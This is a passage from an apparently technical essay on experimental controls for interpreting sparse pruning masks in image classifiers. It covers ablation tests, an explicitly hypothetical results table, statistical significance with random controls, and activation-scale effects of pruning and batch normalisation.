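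| Test | Outweighed penalty | Shared preference | Untouched pixels | Lost inhibition | Pale background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons, same density | More | More | Less | Same | More in pale classes |
| Lower density, same size | Less | Less | More | More | Less in pale classes |
| Lower density, equal n × p | Same | Same | Same | More | Same |
| Objective divided by n | Much less | Same | Same | Same | Same |
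| Random neurons | Same | Same | Same | Same | Less |
| Random mask | Same | Same | Less | Much less | Same |
| Balanced mask | Same | Same | Same | Much less | Same |
| Mean-ablation | Same | Same | Less if neurons were inactive | Same | Same |
| Untrained network | Less | Much less | Same | Less | Much less |
| Inverted colours | Black instead | Black instead | Same | Black instead | Black instead |

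No single row separates all five causes. Shared preference and pale background are the hardest to tell apart, because a pale background is one reason neurons might share a preference for brightness. Comparing the ten classes should help. If the white share is highest for the classes with the palest photographs, the background is a plausible source. If every class is equally white, the preference probably has another origin. With only ten classes, aeroplanes and ships could easily dominate the comparison.

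Several causes may act together. For example, lost inhibition might let pixel values rise, while a pale background determines where they rise. In that case, the balanced masks and the random neurons would each reduce the white share, but neither would reduce it to the level of an untrained network.

### A hypothetical result

The table below gives invented average white shares for the experiment from a grey start. It omits the six combinations with fewer than four connections per colour value, on the assumption that their masks no longer responded to the class.

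| Neurons | p = 1 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/16 | p = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | – | – | – |
| 16 | 13% | 17% | – | – |
| 64 | 12% | 17% | 26% | – |
| 256 | 13% | 18% | 27% | 34% |

The white share hardly changes within each column, so cluster size has no visible effect at a fixed density. Within each row, the share rises as the density falls. On the diagonal, it rises from 13% to 34% although the number of connections stays the same. In the model, b is close to zero and c is negative.

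The controls for 256 neurons at p = 1/64 lead to a different conclusion from the preceding results, which on their own would suggest that sparsity causes white regions.

| Version | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons, scored mask | 34% | 3% |
| Random neurons, scored mask | 33% | 3% |
| Selected neurons, random mask | 13% | 12% |
| Selected neurons, balanced mask | 14% | 11% |
| Inhibitory weights restored | 15% | 10% |
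| Raising weights restored | 36% | 2% |
| Mean-ablation | 34% | 3% |
| Inverted colours | 3% | 34% |

The random mask is as sparse as the scored one, but its images have no more white than those of the full cluster, so sparsity alone is not the cause. Using the balanced mask or restoring inhibitory weights removes most of the extra white, while restoring excitatory weights does not. The pruning score must therefore have kept too few of the weights that darken pixels.

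Randomly chosen neurons give the same result, so the white doesn't depend on selecting neurons for the class. Mean-ablation doesn't change the result either, so the white isn't caused by second-layer neurons that zero-ablation might have switched off. The black shares are also consistent with the colours rising independently. If each rises 70% of the time, white should cover 0.7³ = 34% of the image and black 0.3³ = 3%.

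The correct caption for such an image would be that this pruning method removed inhibition and the optimisation then brightened the affected pixels, not that the original network detects white. This conclusion would apply only to this score, and a method that learns its mask from photographs of all classes might not cause the same imbalance.

### Counting controls and networks

Each cluster's white share needs a comparison with the white shares of its random controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the usual formula for the one-sided p value with B controls:

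p = (1 + number of controls at least as white as the cluster) / (B + 1)

Hod and colleagues used 19 controls, so the smallest possible p value for a single cluster is 1/20, or 0.05. A cluster no different from the controls would still be the whitest of the 20 groups one time in 20. The centred percentile of 0.025 that they assign to first place suits their method of combining many clusters, but it would be too low as the p value for a single cluster.

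Testing many clusters makes 19 controls even less useful. Hod and colleagues corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p values from m tests and counts the k smallest as significant if the largest of them is at most 0.05 × k/m. With 19 controls, no p value can be below 0.05, so k must equal m and either all the tests pass or none do. For only one of 16 combinations to pass, its p value must be as low as 0.05/16, which requires at least 319 controls.

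Running this test only on the four combinations with four connections per colour value takes less compute. The researcher averages the white share over classes and networks before comparing it with the controls, which leaves four tests instead of 200. A result in one of the four combinations can then pass with 79 controls. For ten classes and five networks, this adds 4 × 10 × 5 × 79 = 15,800 masks, or 47,400 images with three starts per mask.

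More controls don't make the images independent, though. All 160 masks from one trained network share its weights, and the three images for each mask are even more closely related. If the white shares of any two masks from the same network have a correlation of 0.1, the 160 masks give only as much information about the average as about 9.5 independent masks would (160 / (1 + 159 × 0.1)). The 800 masks in the whole experiment are then equivalent to about 47 independent ones.

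The safest approach is to treat each trained network as one observation. In the hypothetical result, the scored masks had 21 percentage points more white than the random masks. Suppose the differences in the five networks were 18, 19, 21, 23 and 24 points. Their standard deviation is 2.5, and a 95% confidence interval using the t distribution is about 21 ± 3 points. This is convincing evidence of a large difference, but a difference of one or two points could easily go undetected with only five networks.

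Hod and colleagues also trained five copies of each of their smaller networks, averaged the five p values, and calculated how often such a low average would occur by chance. A single p value of 0.2 is unremarkable, but five independent p values would average 0.2 or lower by chance with a probability of only 1/120, or 0.8%. This method is useful when every network shows the same weak tendency. Training more networks would probably help more, and this is practical when the networks are small. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 copies of a CIFAR-10 network for one of their experiments.

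### Masks that no longer work

A very sparse mask may give a strange image because the network no longer recognises anything, so the researcher should measure how well each masked network performs its task. The class-by-class accuracy that Golechha and colleagues used can mislead, because a masked network that answers "truck" for every photograph has 100% accuracy on trucks. Averaging this accuracy with the share of non-truck photographs that the network correctly rejects gives 50%, which is no better than guessing.

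The class logits before and after masking should also correlate across photographs. The correlation should be positive, because a reversed logit could rise with white where the original rose with black. Excluding every mask that fails these checks would introduce another bias. If only a tenth of the sparsest masks pass, they may be unusual in other ways, such as having more connections to the centre of the image. The results should therefore cover both the full set of masks and the subset that passes. White regions that appear only with the failed masks are weak evidence about the class.

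Masking can also shift activations away from their usual range. When a neuron loses most of its weights, its weighted input sum varies less from image to image, while its bias stays the same. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) links this loss of variation to collapsed predictions in pruned networks. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) repairs this by rescaling each channel to bring its variation closer to that of the full network. A channel whose standard deviation fell from 2 to 0.5 needs a factor of 4. For a channel with almost no variation left, the factor would be very large and mostly amplify noise, so the method moves unreliable factors closer to 1. Repeating the sparsest combinations with this repair would show whether the white regions depend on weakened signals.

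Batch normalisation makes the problem worse, which is why the proposed network doesn't use it. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) explains that the pruned network still divides by the standard deviation saved before pruning. In the same example, the network divides by 2 instead of 0.5, so the channel has a standard deviation of 0.25 after normalisation instead of 1. Updating the saved value to 0.5 corrects the standard deviation but makes the gradient through the channel four times larger. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) derives a similar increase for networks that recompute these statistics during training. In a run with a penalty, the larger gradient alone could make sparse clusters whiter. Anyone who uses a network with batch normalisation should therefore report images with both the old and the updated statistics.

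Updating the statistics can matter a lot. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Removing the same share of weights from every layer left one network with only 38 weights in its first layer, and 17 classes were damaged. Recalculating the statistics with one pass of unlabelled data reduced that number to one. The result also shows why the proposed masks prune only one layer, because two masks with the same overall density can leave very different numbers of connections to the image when they prune several layers.

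A mask that works well on photographs may behave differently on an optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues used this kind of difference to manipulate a ResNet-50. They added units with biases so negative that no photograph activated them, but optimised images could, because these usually cause much larger activations. Pruning could create similar units by accident if it removes weights that normally keep a neuron's total input low.

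But the images may not produce large activations. In *VITAL*'s tests on neurons inside a ResNet50, images from the Fourier method and MACO activated their target neurons less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated them most. The experiment should therefore record, for every image, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds their maximum on the training photographs. If white regions appear mainly in images where this share is high, the network may be responding to those images in a way it never responds to photographs.
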